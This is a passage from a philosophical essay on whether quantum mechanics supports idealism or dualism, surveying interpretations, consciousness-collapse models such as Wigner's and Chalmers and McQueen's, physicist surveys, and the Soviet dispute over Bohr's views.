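The Copenhagen interpretation leaves the measurement problem largely unsolved, because Bohr never said exactly which things count as instruments. Penrose shows how awkward it would be to require a person among them. In his example, the weather on a lifeless planet depends on chance events in atoms, so its atmosphere is in a superposition of many kinds of weather. A rocket photographs the planet and sends the picture to Earth. If states collapse only when a person looks, the planet has no definite weather until someone sees the picture. *Fundamental Physics,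 Existential Risks and Human Futures (2026)* argues that the Copenhagen view does not give a consistent and satisfactory metaphysics. It proposes either reformulating quantum theory or finding a deeper theory that covers both atoms and large objects.

QBism, which Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack developed with others, goes further in tying the theory to its users. A QBist thinks that a quantum state expresses one person's degrees of belief about what she will experience if she acts on the world in various ways. When Anna looks at the pointer, she has a new experience and changes her beliefs, and nothing else has to jump. QBists also hold that the result is personal to Anna, which is as close as any of these views comes to denying mind-independence. They accept that there is a world outside her, which they think is what surprises her when she acts. But they do not use the quantum state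 to describe that world, and a physicalist cannot learn from QBism what Anna is made of.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli proposed relational quantum mechanics in the 1990s. *The Informational Observer in Relational Quantum Mechanics* (Terris, 2026) explains that, in this theory, a system has a state only relative to another system that has interacted with it, and that any physical system can play that part. An electron may have a momentum of 1 relative to a pointer and still have no definite momentum relative to Anna, who has not yet looked, and both descriptions are correct. The theory is easy to mistake for idealism because the facts depend on an "observer", but a stone can be an observer, so the facts do not depend on minds.

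A physicalist who accepts relational quantum mechanics has to restate her view. She can no longer describe a physical duplicate of our world as one that matches a single complete list of facts, since there is no such list. She might say instead that the facts relative to each physical system fix everything else, which seems to preserve what she cares about.

Terris argues that if an observer is just whatever takes part in an interaction, it need not remember anything, and without memories nobody could compare results and confirm quantum theory. She requires a full observer to record results, keep the records and relate them coherently over time. A single atom that interacts with an electron is not a full observer unless it belongs to something with a memory. Terris maintains that this is not dualism, because interacting and remembering are two roles of one physical system.

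### Whether one realist theory is enough

If quantum mechanics refuted realism, the view that an objective world exists independently of our minds, then no such world could make the theory's predictions true. Allori and Bricmont reply that de Broglie and Bohm described one that does. Its particles have positions even when nobody is looking, and measurements in it are ordinary physical interactions. This one consistent example is enough to show that quantum mechanics does not refute realism. It also shows that the theory does not refute determinism, and that physicists can state its laws without mentioning consciousness, which the physicist Eugene Wigner thought impossible.

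The argument does not depend on Bohm's theory being true, or even likely. Allori and Bricmont acknowledge in a footnote that GRW and many worlds also describe a world independent of observers, but they think both face serious difficulties. A realist who dislikes Bohm's particles can therefore use one of those theories, though only many worlds would also give her determinism.

Critics can reply that Bohm's theory has drawbacks of its own. Allori and Bricmont grant some of them: distant particles affect each other directly, nobody can know exactly where the particles are, and the wave function is a very strange object. Deutsch adds that the terms of the wave function that contain no particles still evolve just as they do in Everett's theory. If those terms are enough to make people in many worlds, Bohm's theory has many worlds too, and the particles only mark one of them. A Bohmian answers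 that people are made of particles, so there are no people in the terms without particles.

None of this makes the theory inconsistent, and the argument needs only consistency. A more serious problem is that the two laws above apply only to a fixed number of particles moving much more slowly than light. Bohmians have built versions for relativistic physics, but these generally need a preferred way of dividing spacetime into successive moments, which relativity does not provide and experiments could not detect. Someone could fairly say that the counterexample is complete only for the older, nonrelativistic part of quantum theory. Everett's many-worlds theory needs no such addition, though, so a critic of realism would still have to find something wrong with it.

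Allori and Bricmont also make a stronger claim, that Bohm's theory is the natural completion of quantum mechanics. Judging this claim does require weighing the theory's drawbacks against those of its rivals. A reader who finds action at a distance harder to believe than two Annas has no reason to accept the stronger claim, but still has good reason to accept that quantum mechanics does not refute realism.

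### What physicists say they believe

*Nature* surveyed physicists in 2025, a hundred years after Heisenberg's founding paper on quantum mechanics. It contacted 15,582 and received 1,101 replies, according to Gizmodo's *Survey of 1,000 Experts Shows Quantum Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything* (2025). *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an open online survey, run through *Physics Magazine* in summer 2025, that received 1,675 replies.

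| Preferred view | *Nature* | Afshordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | 35.7% |
| Information-based, such as QBism | 17% | under 11% |
| Many worlds | 15% | 11% |
| De Broglie-Bohm | 7% | under 11% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | under 11% |

Neither survey used a random sample, and results vary a great deal with the people asked. *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2025) collects earlier polls. At a conference called Quantum Theory Without Observers, 63 per cent of 76 respondents chose de Broglie and Bohm's theory and 4 per cent chose Copenhagen. In a 2016 survey of 149 physicists at eight universities, 2 per cent chose de Broglie and Bohm's theory, 39 per cent chose Copenhagen, and 36 per cent had no preference.

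CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports that only 24 per cent of respondents to the *Nature* survey called their preferred interpretation correct. Most of the others regarded it as an adequate placeholder or a useful tool. The philosopher Tim Maudlin told Gizmodo that the survey's categories were misleading and invited contradictory answers, and concluded that physicists do not think clearly about these questions. Three quarters of the respondents expected a more complete theory to replace quantum theory. This gives physicalists a reason not to define "physical" by today's physics.

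Physicists who favour the Copenhagen interpretation also disagree about what the wave function is. SelfAwarePatterns' *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics*, a blog post about the *Nature* survey, reports that 29 per cent of the Copenhagen supporters surveyed thought the wave function was real, while 63 per cent thought it represented information. Among all respondents, 36 per cent thought it at least partly real, 47 per cent called it a mathematical tool, and 8 per cent said it represents subjective beliefs.

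The survey also asked whether a measurement needs an observer. Nine per cent said that it needs a conscious one, 56 per cent said that it needs an observer but that interaction with a large-scale environment can count as one, and 28 per cent said that it needs none. So 84 per cent of these physicists, including many who support Copenhagen, thought that a measurement can happen without a mind.

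## Theories that give consciousness a role in measurement

In the *Nature* survey, 9 per cent of physicists said that a measurement needs a conscious observer, a view that some eminent physicists once defended. Eugene Wigner argued in 1961, two years before he won a Nobel Prize, that conscious minds collapse quantum states. The physicist Rudolf Peierls denied that physics could describe the whole of a human being, including what she knows. If either was right, quantum mechanics itself gives physicists a reason to doubt physicalism. How strong that reason is depends on what consciousness is, and people who give it a role in measurement disagree about that.

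### The movable cut

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann, who gave quantum theory its standard axioms, divided a measurement into the thing observed, the measuring instrument and the "actual observer". Collapse belongs at the boundary between the observed side and the observing side, but he found that the instrument can go on either side.

Suppose Anna's electron starts in the state a·one + b·two. If the state collapses when the electron meets the apparatus, the electron ends up in the state "one" with probability |a|², and the pointer then moves to 1. If it collapses only when Anna looks, the Schrödinger equation first produces a·one·reads1 + b·two·reads2, and her look turns this into one·reads1, again with probability |a|². Anna therefore sees each result with the same frequency in both cases. The same reasoning allows the cut to be moved into her eye and her brain.

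The philosophers Chalmers and McQueen, who have built a theory of this kind, think von Neumann never decided whether instruments or conscious observers cause collapse (*Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, 2021). Allori and Bricmont think he saw collapse as only a change in our knowledge. The physicists Fritz London and Edmond Bauer were more explicit in 1939, when they wrote of "the essential role played by the consciousness of the observer", although the philosopher Steven French interprets the passage differently.

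The movable cut shows only that ordinary results do not show where collapse happens. That is no reason to place collapse at the mind, but Wigner tried to supply one.

### Wigner's friend

The philosopher Jeffrey Barrett (2014), in *Quantum Mechanics and Dualism*, reconstructs Wigner's argument of 1961. Wigner leaves a friend in a closed laboratory with a device that measures the spin of an atom in the state (up + down)/√2. The friend looks at the device while Wigner waits outside. If the friend, the device and the atom all obey the Schrödinger equation, the laboratory ends up in the state

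(up·points-up·sees-up + down·points-down·sees-down)/√2

Wigner then goes in and asks what the friend saw. His argument runs as follows:

1. A thing has a definite property only if its quantum state gives that property a probability of 1.
2. Anything without a mind obeys the Schrödinger equation, so an unconscious instrument in the friend's place would end up in the superposition, with no definite result.
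3. If Wigner asks the friend what he felt about the result before the question, he will answer that he had already seen it.
4. The friend is right about that.
5. The state was therefore already up·points-up·sees-up or down·points-down·sees-down before Wigner asked.
6. The friend did something to the state that an unconscious instrument could not have done, so consciousness has a special role in quantum mechanics.

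Wigner recognised that one could deny the fourth step without contradiction, but he called this "an unnatural attitude, approaching solipsism". Few people will want to deny it, because that means believing that other people have no definite experiences until one talks to them.

The other steps are much easier to reject. Followers of de Broglie and Bohm deny the first, and collapse theorists deny the second. Everettians agree that the friend had already seen a result, but think there are now two friends, each of whom is right.

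Wigner also cannot use the friend's answer to show that anything collapsed. By the reasoning that Albert applied to an observer's beliefs, the friend would say that he already knew the result whether or not a collapse had occurred.

Bohm's and Everett's theories were already in print when Wigner wrote, though GRW was still a quarter of a century away.

Wigner thought that the collapse was a real event that an experiment could in principle detect. Barrett describes a quantity of the whole laboratory that has the value +1 in the superposition above and −1 in the same superposition with a minus sign between its terms. If nothing has collapsed, measuring this quantity gives +1 every time. If the friend has collapsed the state, the laboratory is in one of the two single terms, and the measurement gives +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The test resembles turning the magnet on its side to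 distinguish a superposition of spins from a mixture. But nobody can carry it out on a person, because every stray photon and air molecule that touches the laboratory destroys the interference. Later physicists have added more friends and laboratories to ask whether facts are the same for everyone.

Wigner later abandoned this view, as Butterfield mentions. By the end of the 1970s, influenced partly by the physicist Dieter Zeh's work on decoherence, he had come to think it was a mistake to treat large objects as isolated systems that obey the Schrödinger equation. He then looked for an account of collapse that did not depend on minds.

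### Barr's argument from probability and knowledge

The physicist Stephen Barr, president of the Society of Catholic Scientists, defends a version of the argument in *Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Minds* (Church Life Journal, 2025). He begins with the idea that an event can have a probability only if at some point it either happens or does not. Giving Jane a 70 per cent chance of passing her French exam makes sense only if she will eventually pass or fail. The Schrödinger equation gives a radioactive nucleus a 50 per cent chance of surviving one half-life and a 25 per cent chance of surviving two, and the figure never reaches zero, so the equation never yields an actual decay.

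Barr, following Peierls, thinks that a quantum state encodes someone's knowledge, so the probability of an outcome jumps to 0 or 100 per cent when someone learns the result. As Peierls put it, "knowledge requires somebody who knows". On this view a Geiger counter cannot cause the jump, because a larger wave function describing both the counter and the nucleus it monitors would still contain both possibilities. Including the observer's eyes and brain in the wave function would not change this. Barr argues that something about the observer must remain outside the wave function, or no probability would ever become a fact, and he concludes that some aspect of the mind is not physical.

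Barr's treatment of Wigner's friend undermines this. Suppose the friend sees at three o'clock that the nucleus has decayed, and Wigner hears about it at nine. Barr says the friend's wave function collapses at three and Wigner's at nine, because each encodes one person's knowledge. So for six hours Wigner's wave function contains both possibilities, although there is already a fact about what happened. On this view, an uncollapsed wave function shows only that the person using it has not learned the result, so an uncollapsed wave function for a Geiger counter does not show that the counter has no result.

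Barr's remarks on Schrödinger's cat raise the same difficulty. He points out that whoever opens the box can use the dead cat's temperature to work out how long ago it died. The death therefore seems to have been a definite event before anyone knew about it.

Barr could reply that physics leaves something out because quantum theory does not describe that event. Perhaps it does, but what it leaves out is the result of the experiment, and the argument gives no reason to think that results are mental. De Broglie and Bohm, for example, accounted for results by adding particles with definite positions to the theory.

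Barr acknowledges that a physicalist can avoid his conclusion by accepting many worlds or by replacing standard quantum mechanics. He thinks many worlds cannot account for probabilities. He rejects Bohm's theory and GRW because they lose much of the beauty of quantum mechanics and because he doubts they can match all of its successes. Some of these are good reasons to dislike the physicalist's options, but they do not make physicalism inconsistent with quantum mechanics.

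### Minds without collapse

One can also reach dualism without collapse. Wolfgang Pauli came close to doing so in a 1954 letter to Max Born. He thought the quantum state was the whole physical truth and saw no basic difference between small and large objects. He concluded that the definite result of an observation was "a 'creation' existing outside the laws of nature".

Barrett (2006), in *A Quantum-Mechanical Argument for Mind–Body Dualism*, turns this line of thought into a proof from four assumptions:

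- No collapse: every physical thing always obeys the Schrödinger equation.
- State completeness: the quantum state is the complete physical truth.
- No branching: after a measurement there is one observer with at most one result.
- Empirical consistency: any result that has a term in the initial superposition can occur.

Anna's electron started in the state (one + two)/√2, so the first assumption implies that she ends up in an equal superposition of believing 1 and believing 2. The second implies that this state is everything physical about her, and the third that she has only one result, say 1. But the state is symmetrical between 1 and 2, so nothing in it makes her result 1. An unequal superposition would not determine her result either, since the fourth assumption allows the result with the smaller term to occur too. Anna's belief must therefore depend on something nonphysical.

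Albert and the philosopher Barry Loewer worked out theories of this kind in 1988. In the single-mind version, Anna has a non-physical mind that is always in a definite state. When her brain enters the superposition, her mind moves at random to one of the beliefs, with probabilities given by the Born rule. The quantum state continues to evolve as before.

If Ben reads the same pointer, Anna's mind may go to 1 while his goes to 2. When she asks him what he saw, she hears him say "1", because his brain and speech agree with the pointer in the term her mind follows. But his mind follows the other term, so she is talking to a body without a mind, which philosophers call a mindless hulk.

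Albert and Loewer's many-minds theory avoids this by associating infinitely many minds with every brain, so every body that speaks has minds. If the chance of seeing 1 is |a|², that proportion of Anna's minds come to believe 1, and the rest believe 2. The quantum state fixes these proportions, and to that extent the mental depends on the physical, but it does not fix what any particular mind believes. Barrett points out that each of the many minds is as independent of the physical state as the one mind was.

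These theories contradict physicalism more directly than Wigner's does. Two worlds could have the same laws and the same physical history, and yet a given mind could believe 1 in one world and 2 in the other. The mental therefore does not supervene on the physical, even among worlds with our laws of nature. But causal closure survives, because these minds have no physical effects. This dualism has the drawback that nobody's beliefs ever affect what they say, since Anna's mouth enters a superposition of saying "1" and saying "2" whichever result her mind believes.

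Barrett does not think that quantum mechanics requires dualism. He would sooner deny that the quantum state is complete, as Bohm did, or that a measurement has only one result, as Everett did. He remarks that Bohm's theory is dualistic too, because it has both a wave and particles, each with its own law, but it still allows a physical explanation of minds.

His 2006 paper also gives the best reason to prefer a theory with minds in it. Bohm's theory and GRW give things definite or nearly definite positions, so they give Anna a definite belief only if a difference in belief is always a difference in where some particles are. A theory that makes her beliefs definite by law does not depend on any such fact about brains. But Barrett admits that this guarantee is ad hoc. What biologists know about nerves also supports the physical theories, since a nerve cell fires by moving ions from one place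 to another.

### Chalmers and McQueen's model

Albert objected that Wigner had no real theory. If conscious beings make quantum states collapse, nobody can predict how things will move without knowing exactly which of them are conscious, and the ordinary word "conscious" is not precise enough to settle that. Chalmers and McQueen try to provide that precision. They explore the idea without endorsing it, and both have considerable sympathy for many worlds.

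They assume that consciousness has a physical correlate, a set of brain states that match a person's total conscious states one for one. A total conscious state is everything that it is like to be that person at a moment. Let c1 be the correlate of seeing the pointer at 1 and c2 the correlate of seeing it at 2. The electron, the pointer, Anna's eyes and the early stages of her visual system all enter a superposition, as the Schrödinger equation requires. When the process reaches the correlate, the equation would give

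a·one·reads1·eye1·c1 + b·two·reads2·eye2·c2

But the correlate resists superposition, so the state collapses to the first term with probability |a|² or to the second with probability |b|². Because the correlate in Anna's brain is entangled with the pointer and the electron, its collapse gives them definite states too. The law always acts on the same quantity, whereas in the physicist Henry Stapp's theory the observer's mind must also choose which quantity to measure.

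In the simplest version, the physical correlate of consciousness can never be in a superposition. Wigner's remarks suggest this version, because he thought it absurd that his friend could be in a superposition of experiences. Chalmers and McQueen show that it fails because of the quantum Zeno effect.

Suppose Anna is asleep and unconscious. The Schrödinger equation changes states continuously, so it can take her brain from "unconscious" to "conscious" only through superpositions of the two. For a short time t, the size of the "conscious" term grows in proportion to t, so its probability is about kt² for some constant k. If the collapse law acts n times at equal intervals over a short time T, then each time she has a chance of about k(T/n)² of becoming conscious, and otherwise she returns to being fully unconscious. Her total chance of waking is about n × k(T/n)², or kT²/n. If the law acts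 a hundred times, she is a hundred times less likely to wake than if it acts once. If it acts continuously, she never wakes, and for the same reason consciousness could not have appeared in a universe that began without it.

Their approximate version allows the correlate to be in a superposition, but makes the superposition unstable. They take the mathematics from continuous spontaneous localisation, in which the state ψ changes in a short time dt by

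dψ = [−(i/ħ)H dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − (λ/2)(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ

The first term alone gives the Schrödinger equation. A is the quantity that resists superposition, ⟨A⟩ is its average value in the state ψ, dW is a small random jolt, and λ sets the speed of collapse. If A has a definite value, A − ⟨A⟩ gives zero and only the Schrödinger equation remains. Otherwise the jolts move weight back and forth between the terms of the superposition until one term has all the weight.

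Chalmers and McQueen borrow a gambling analogy from the physicist Philip Pearle. Two players with $60 and $40 bet a dollar at a time on coin tosses until one has no money left. The player who started with $60 wins 60 per cent of the time, just as a superposition collapses to a term with |a|² = 0.6 60 per cent of the time.

In Pearle's theory, A is the amount of mass in each place. Chalmers and McQueen need a quantity for consciousness, which they take from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. The theory assigns any network a number, Φ, that measures how far the causal powers of the whole exceed those of its parts. According to the theory, a system is conscious if its Φ is higher than that of any system inside it or any system that contains it.

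Chalmers and McQueen propose that the quantity that resists superposition is the Q-shape, a mathematical structure meant to represent what an experience is like as well as how much consciousness there is. The further apart the two Q-shapes in a superposition are, the faster it collapses. Φ alone would not be enough. If a person in a dark room looked at a screen in a superposition of green and blue, they would enter a superposition of seeing green and seeing blue. Both experiences presumably have the same Φ, so Φ would not be in superposition and nothing would collapse.

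Much of this has yet to be worked out. Integrated information theory is controversial and applies to abstract networks rather than to physical objects. Physicists have developed quantum versions of it, but none yet gives a Q-shape for every physical state, and the equation does not cover superpositions of systems with different numbers of parts.

The approximate version also loses much of the appeal of Wigner's idea. People would be in small superpositions of conscious states most or all of the time. Chalmers and McQueen think such a superposition might be an unfamiliar kind of experience that nobody can notice or report, and they count these superpositions as a significant drawback. If a mind can be in a superposition, the supposed absurdity of such a state no longer explains why quantum states collapse.

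An older worry is that objects would have no definite state when nobody is looking at them. Einstein told the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1953 that he did not believe his bed spread out all over the room when he was away and jumped into the corner when he opened the door. Chalmers and McQueen reply that ordinary objects interact so much with conscious beings that they will usually be in definite states already. Only an isolated device would stay in a superposition, which they find no stranger than the superposed early universe that many cosmologists accept.

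### Okon and Sebastián's version

Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, responded to an early draft of Chalmers and McQueen's work with a similar model. They also adapt continuous spontaneous localisation, but in their model integrated information itself drives the collapse. They present this as an objective collapse theory, like GRW, and regard it as fully consistent with materialism. Integrated information is a physical quantity, so nothing outside physics has to act on the brain.

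Chalmers and McQueen object that the case of the green and blue screen defeats this model. According to them, Okon and Sebastián answer that decoherence makes superpositions of different experiences with the same Φ extremely unlikely. Chalmers and McQueen are not persuaded, and their objection seems right, because decoherence stops the two terms from interfering but does not make their values of Φ differ.

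Okon and Sebastián also distinguish a superposition of seeing the pointer at 1 and seeing it at 2 from a definite experience of a pointer in a superposition. This affects every theory of this kind, because a law that prevents the first does not rule out the second. Yet nobody reports seeing pointers in superpositions, and Okon and Sebastián suggest an evolutionary explanation. If they are right, the collapse law does not have to explain by itself why the world looks as it does, because natural selection also shaped what people can perceive.

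### Tests

Anyone who claims that consciousness causes collapse must identify a superposition that conscious systems cannot sustain. In 2019 experimenters observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms. Chalmers and McQueen think this result is a problem for anyone who holds both that collapse is quick and that even very simple things are conscious.

Experiments on quantum computers could test this model sooner than experiments on people. According to integrated information theory, two units that keep swapping their states have a Φ of 1, so even this pair would be slightly conscious. The pair has this Φ both when only the first unit is on and when both are off, but the two states have different Q-shapes. If a superposition of these states shows normal interference, then either integrated information theory is wrong or collapse is not quick. In 2016, experimenters built a related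 device, a quantum gate in a superposition of swapping two bits and leaving them alone. It did not settle the matter, because the bits did not feed back into each other and Φ was probably zero.

Chalmers and McQueen expect attempts to create such superpositions to succeed. They could then say that only systems with a much higher Φ are conscious or that collapse is slow, or choose another theory of consciousness. These options make the general idea hard to refute, though experiments could rule out any exact version.

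In 2012 the parapsychologist Dean Radin and his colleagues reported experiments that looked for a more direct influence of minds on matter. They passed light through two slits, which produces an interference pattern of bright and dark bands, and the pattern seemed to weaken slightly when participants directed their attention towards the apparatus. In 2019 Jan Walleczek and Nikolaus von Stillfried published a controlled replication of 10,000 trials, which they had commissioned Radin to carry out blind. It did not confirm the original finding. A statistically significant effect did appear in some sham runs in which nobody took part, so the method can produce false positives.

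Even if the effect of attention had been real, Chalmers and McQueen's model would not have predicted it. In their model, a person collapses a state when it becomes entangled with the correlate of her consciousness, as when she reads a dial. Thinking about a sealed box does not entangle her brain with the path of the light inside.

Nobody has yet observed a collapse that the Schrödinger equation and decoherence could not account for. Barrett notes that every system physicists have isolated well enough has obeyed the equation. Conscious creatures are among the hardest things to isolate, so this evidence does not refute Wigner. It does not support him either. Physicists find definite results whenever they look, but they would also do so if the pointer collapsed the state, if particles always had definite positions, or if there were many worlds.

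### If such a theory were confirmed

Butterfield uses the theories of Wigner and Stapp to test the definition of physicalism. Anyone who thinks that minds collapse quantum states has to say which quantity becomes definite and when. If strict laws that can be stated in entirely physical terms answer both questions, then physicalism is true in the version that Butterfield prefers, which covers only worlds with our laws. But he thinks that physicalism is still intuitively false in that case, because quantum states collapse only where there is consciousness.

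Causal closure has a similar weakness. In the dualist version of Chalmers and McQueen's model, the physical state of Anna's brain determines the probability of each result, but only because a law connects her brain with a non-physical experience, which causes the collapse. Someone could claim that closure still holds because an earlier physical cause is sufficient, but a physicalist who asserts closure means to rule out non-physical causes like this experience.

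The theories contradict physicalism in different places:

| Theory | Does the quantum state collapse? | Do the physical facts fix the mental ones? | Do non-physical minds affect matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wigner in 1961 | yes, when someone becomes conscious of a result | unsettled, as he gave no detailed laws | yes |
| Chalmers and McQueen, dualist version | yes, because experience resists superposition | only in worlds with our laws | yes |
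| Chalmers and McQueen, materialist version | yes, because a physical property resists superposition | yes | there are none |
| Okon and Sebastián | yes, because integrated information resists superposition | yes, if consciousness is physical | there are none, if consciousness is physical |
| Albert and Loewer, single mind | never | no, not even in worlds with our laws | no |
| Albert and Loewer, many minds | never | only the proportion of minds with each belief | no |

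Butterfield's verdict is right about the dualist version but too quick about the materialist one. In the materialist version, the collapse law concerns a physical arrangement, like the special laws Broad believed in, and no world could match ours physically and lack our experiences. Physicalism would therefore be true even when we consider worlds with different laws.

No experiment could distinguish the view that consciousness collapses quantum states from the view that its physical correlates do. Chalmers and McQueen describe a "quantum zombie" world, in which the physical correlates collapse quantum states by themselves and nobody has any experiences. Instruments and people in that world behave exactly as they do in ours. Finding that human beings collapse quantum states and rocks do not would be a surprising discovery about human beings, but it would not settle whether experiences or brain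 states cause the collapse.

The discovery would still help the dualist considerably. According to Chalmers and McQueen, philosophers' most common argument against property dualism is that every physical effect has only physical causes, so a non-physical experience could not cause anything physical. Philosophers take this premise from physics, while many physicists reject the idea that consciousness collapses quantum states because it seems to require dualism. Each objection relies on the other, and both would be much weaker if physicists found that brains do something at the moment of experience that other matter does not. The physicalist could still say that the experience is the brain state, but she could no longer cite physics to rule out a non-physical cause.

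Materialism in the older sense would be less threatened. In Chalmers and McQueen's account of the early universe, matter exists in a vast superposition for eons before there are any minds. When a term containing a conscious creature first appears in the superposition, its probability is tiny, so the universe almost always collapses back to a state without consciousness. After enough repetitions, it collapses to a state with consciousness. Matter still comes first and minds still arise from it, although much about the world is indefinite until they do.

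Victor Cousin's spiritualism would gain even less from these theories. The dualism in Chalmers and McQueen's model concerns properties of brains, and gives no reason to believe in a soul that could exist without a brain. Albert and Loewer's single mind is more like a soul, since it is not physical and stays the same mind over time. But it cannot move the body, and what it believes about the pointer is a matter of chance.

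## The Soviet dispute over whether quantum mechanics is idealist

After the Second World War, philosophers and some physicists in the Soviet Union accused Niels Bohr and his followers of covertly giving minds a role in physics, as Wigner did openly. They charged that the Copenhagen interpretation was idealism expressed as physics. This was a dangerous accusation because materialism was the official philosophy of the state. Both sides called themselves materialists, and most of them took their idea of materialism from a book that Vladimir Lenin had published in 1909, before quantum mechanics existed.

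### Lenin on the disappearance of matter

Around 1900 physicists found that atoms contain electrons, and some suspected that an electron's mass was only an effect of its electric field. The French physicist Louis Houllevigue wrote that "the atom dematerialises, matter disappears". Several Russian Marxists had already taken up the ideas of Ernst Mach, the Austrian physicist who held that our knowledge comes from sensations and cannot go beyond them. One of them, Nikolai Valentinov, cited the new physics as proof that materialism could not be the foundation of science.

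In *Materialism and Empirio-Criticism*, Lenin answered that physicists had only learned more about what bodies are made of. They had found that impenetrability, inertia and constant mass belong to matter only in certain states. He thought this left materialism intact, because the only property of matter that a materialist has to recognise is "the property of being an objective reality, of existing outside our mind". For him, the right question was whether electrons and the ether exist independently of human minds, and he thought physicists had already answered yes by accepting that nature was older than humanity.

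Physicists soon stopped believing in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. A materialist who had defined matter by the physics of 1909 would have been wrong, as Hempel's dilemma predicts. Lenin's definition survived because it does not list what exists. He expected such revisions, and wrote that "the electron is as inexhaustible as the atom". He also separated materialism from mechanism. He accepted that the laws of mechanics might follow from deeper laws of electromagnetism, and complained that physicists who had rightly found mechanism too narrow had rejected matter too.

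Lenin's definition also has an advantage over defining the physical by a finished physics, since we can understand it without waiting for physics to be finished. But it excludes very little. Berkeley thought that God perceives the tree in the courtyard when no human being does, so for him the tree exists outside our minds. Objective idealists, such as Hegel on the usual reading, hold that reality is fundamentally mental or rational but does not depend on human thought. Even a soul would qualify as matter, because Ben's soul, if he has one, exists outside Anna's mind.

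Lenin could reply that "mind" means any mind, including God's, which would rule out Berkeley's view. To rule out souls he needs a further claim, which he made elsewhere. Mattick (1960), a Marxist critic of Lenin, quotes him as calling mind "the highest product of matter". Lenin's materialism therefore consists of two claims, that the world does not depend on minds and that minds come from matter. The Soviet dispute about quantum mechanics was almost entirely about the first.

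Mattick also objects that Mach never denied that an external world exists, only that we can know more of it than experience shows. The Dutch astronomer and Marxist Anton Pannekoek complained in *Lenin as Philosopher* (1938) that Lenin knew this. Where Mach wrote that the world consists of "our" sensations, Lenin declared the word illegitimate and attacked him as if he had written "my". Lenin was refuting what he thought Mach ought to have believed. Some of Bohr's Soviet critics later argued in the same way.

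### Physicists who thought materialism was finished

Several eminent physicists themselves linked quantum theory to idealism, so the link was not an invention of Bohr's critics. In *Physics and Philosophy*, Heisenberg (1958) described a rigid frame of nineteenth-century ideas in which matter was the primary reality and the mind a kind of mirror of it. He thought relativity and quantum theory had dissolved this frame. In a passage that Pérez-Jara quotes, he wrote that "the ontology of materialism rested upon the illusion" that the direct actuality of the things around us extends to atoms.

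Heisenberg's point counts against anyone who thinks that an electron always has a definite place, as a table does, but not against Lenin, who had asserted only that electrons exist whether or not we think of them. Lenin wrote that the new physics led to the "unity of matter". Heisenberg likewise wrote that collisions at high energy had finally proved the unity of matter, since all particles can turn into one another and consist of one substance, "which we may call energy or universal matter". He also expected that people in Communist countries who really understood modern physics would feel how narrow their doctrines were, but some of the best Soviet physicists understood it very well and remained Marxists.

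The English astronomer Arthur Eddington had gone further in *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), where he wrote that "the stuff of the world is mind-stuff". He argued that physicists know only the readings on their instruments and the mathematical relations between them, which do not reveal the inner nature of whatever produces the readings. Since our own consciousness is the only thing whose inner nature we know, he thought it reasonable to suppose that everything else is of a similar kind. This argument does not depend on quantum theory, and Eddington could have based it on Newton's mechanics.

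His fellow astronomer James Jeans wrote in *The Mysterious Universe* (1930) that the universe was beginning to look "more like a great thought than like a great machine". He was impressed that mathematics people had worked out in their heads fitted nature so well. But describing a thing with mathematics does not make it mental, just as actuaries do not make deaths mental by describing them with mathematics.

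The English philosopher Susan Stebbing replied to both in *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937). Eddington had written that a plank is mostly empty space, so that stepping on it is like stepping on a swarm of flies. Stebbing answered that we learn what "solid" means from things like planks, so if a plank is not solid, we no longer know what Eddington is denying. Physicists have discovered what the solidity of planks consists in, not that planks lack it. Her answer applies equally to the claim that matter has disappeared. She thought the new physics gave idealism no support, though she was not defending materialism.

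Soviet writers paid more attention to Pascual Jordan, who had helped to create quantum mechanics and later joined the Nazi party. According to *Probability, Marxism, and Quantum Ensembles* (Kojevnikov, 2019), they regularly quoted his claim that quantum mechanics had disproved materialism. Jordan had also tried to present the Copenhagen interpretation as compatible with Nazi ideology. The Soviet theorist Vladimir Fock, who had once written papers with Jordan, was so outraged that he broke off relations with him.

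### The attack on Markov

Soviet physicists adopted quantum mechanics quickly, and by the 1940s every university taught it. They argued about how to interpret it. In 1936 the young physicist Konstantin Nikolsky proposed that quantum mechanics describes large collections of particles and does not apply to a single particle. Fock, who had taught him the subject, objected. Nikolsky replied in 1937 that Bohr's view always came with Mach's kind of idealism, and he named four physicists who protected it: Fock, Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Matvei Bronstein.

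This was at the height of Stalin's purges. The historians Martinez and Lacki list Bronstein among the victims, and Landau spent a year in prison from 1938. The police arrested Fock twice and held him for four days the second time. Whatever the reasons for each arrest, being accused of disloyalty to the official philosophy was frightening. Fock is said to have remarked that cowardice does not affect the probability of arrest, and in 1938 he published a defence of the Copenhagen interpretation in the leading Marxist philosophical journal.

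In June 1947 Andrei Zhdanov, the Communist Party secretary who oversaw ideology, told a meeting of philosophers to fight harder against bourgeois ideas. In his only paragraph on physics, he ridiculed the idea that electrons have free will and attempts to depict matter as merely a superposition of waves. His aide Sergei Suvorov, a physicist by training, warned him that people who rejected modern physics would quote the remark about waves to claim the Party's support.

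In an article in the new journal *Voprosy Filosofii* (Problems of Philosophy), the theoretical physicist Moisei Markov tried to give Bohr's complementarity a consistently materialist meaning. Complementarity is the principle that an electron's wave-like and particle-like features can be observed only in separate experiments. Markov kept the principle but replaced words that sounded subjective, writing "imprecision" for "uncertainty" and calling the laws "probabilistic" instead of "acausal". He described the human observer as "in his physical capacity, a macro-instrument". This removed consciousness from measurement, because an observer in Markov's sense is a large body that interacts with small ones.

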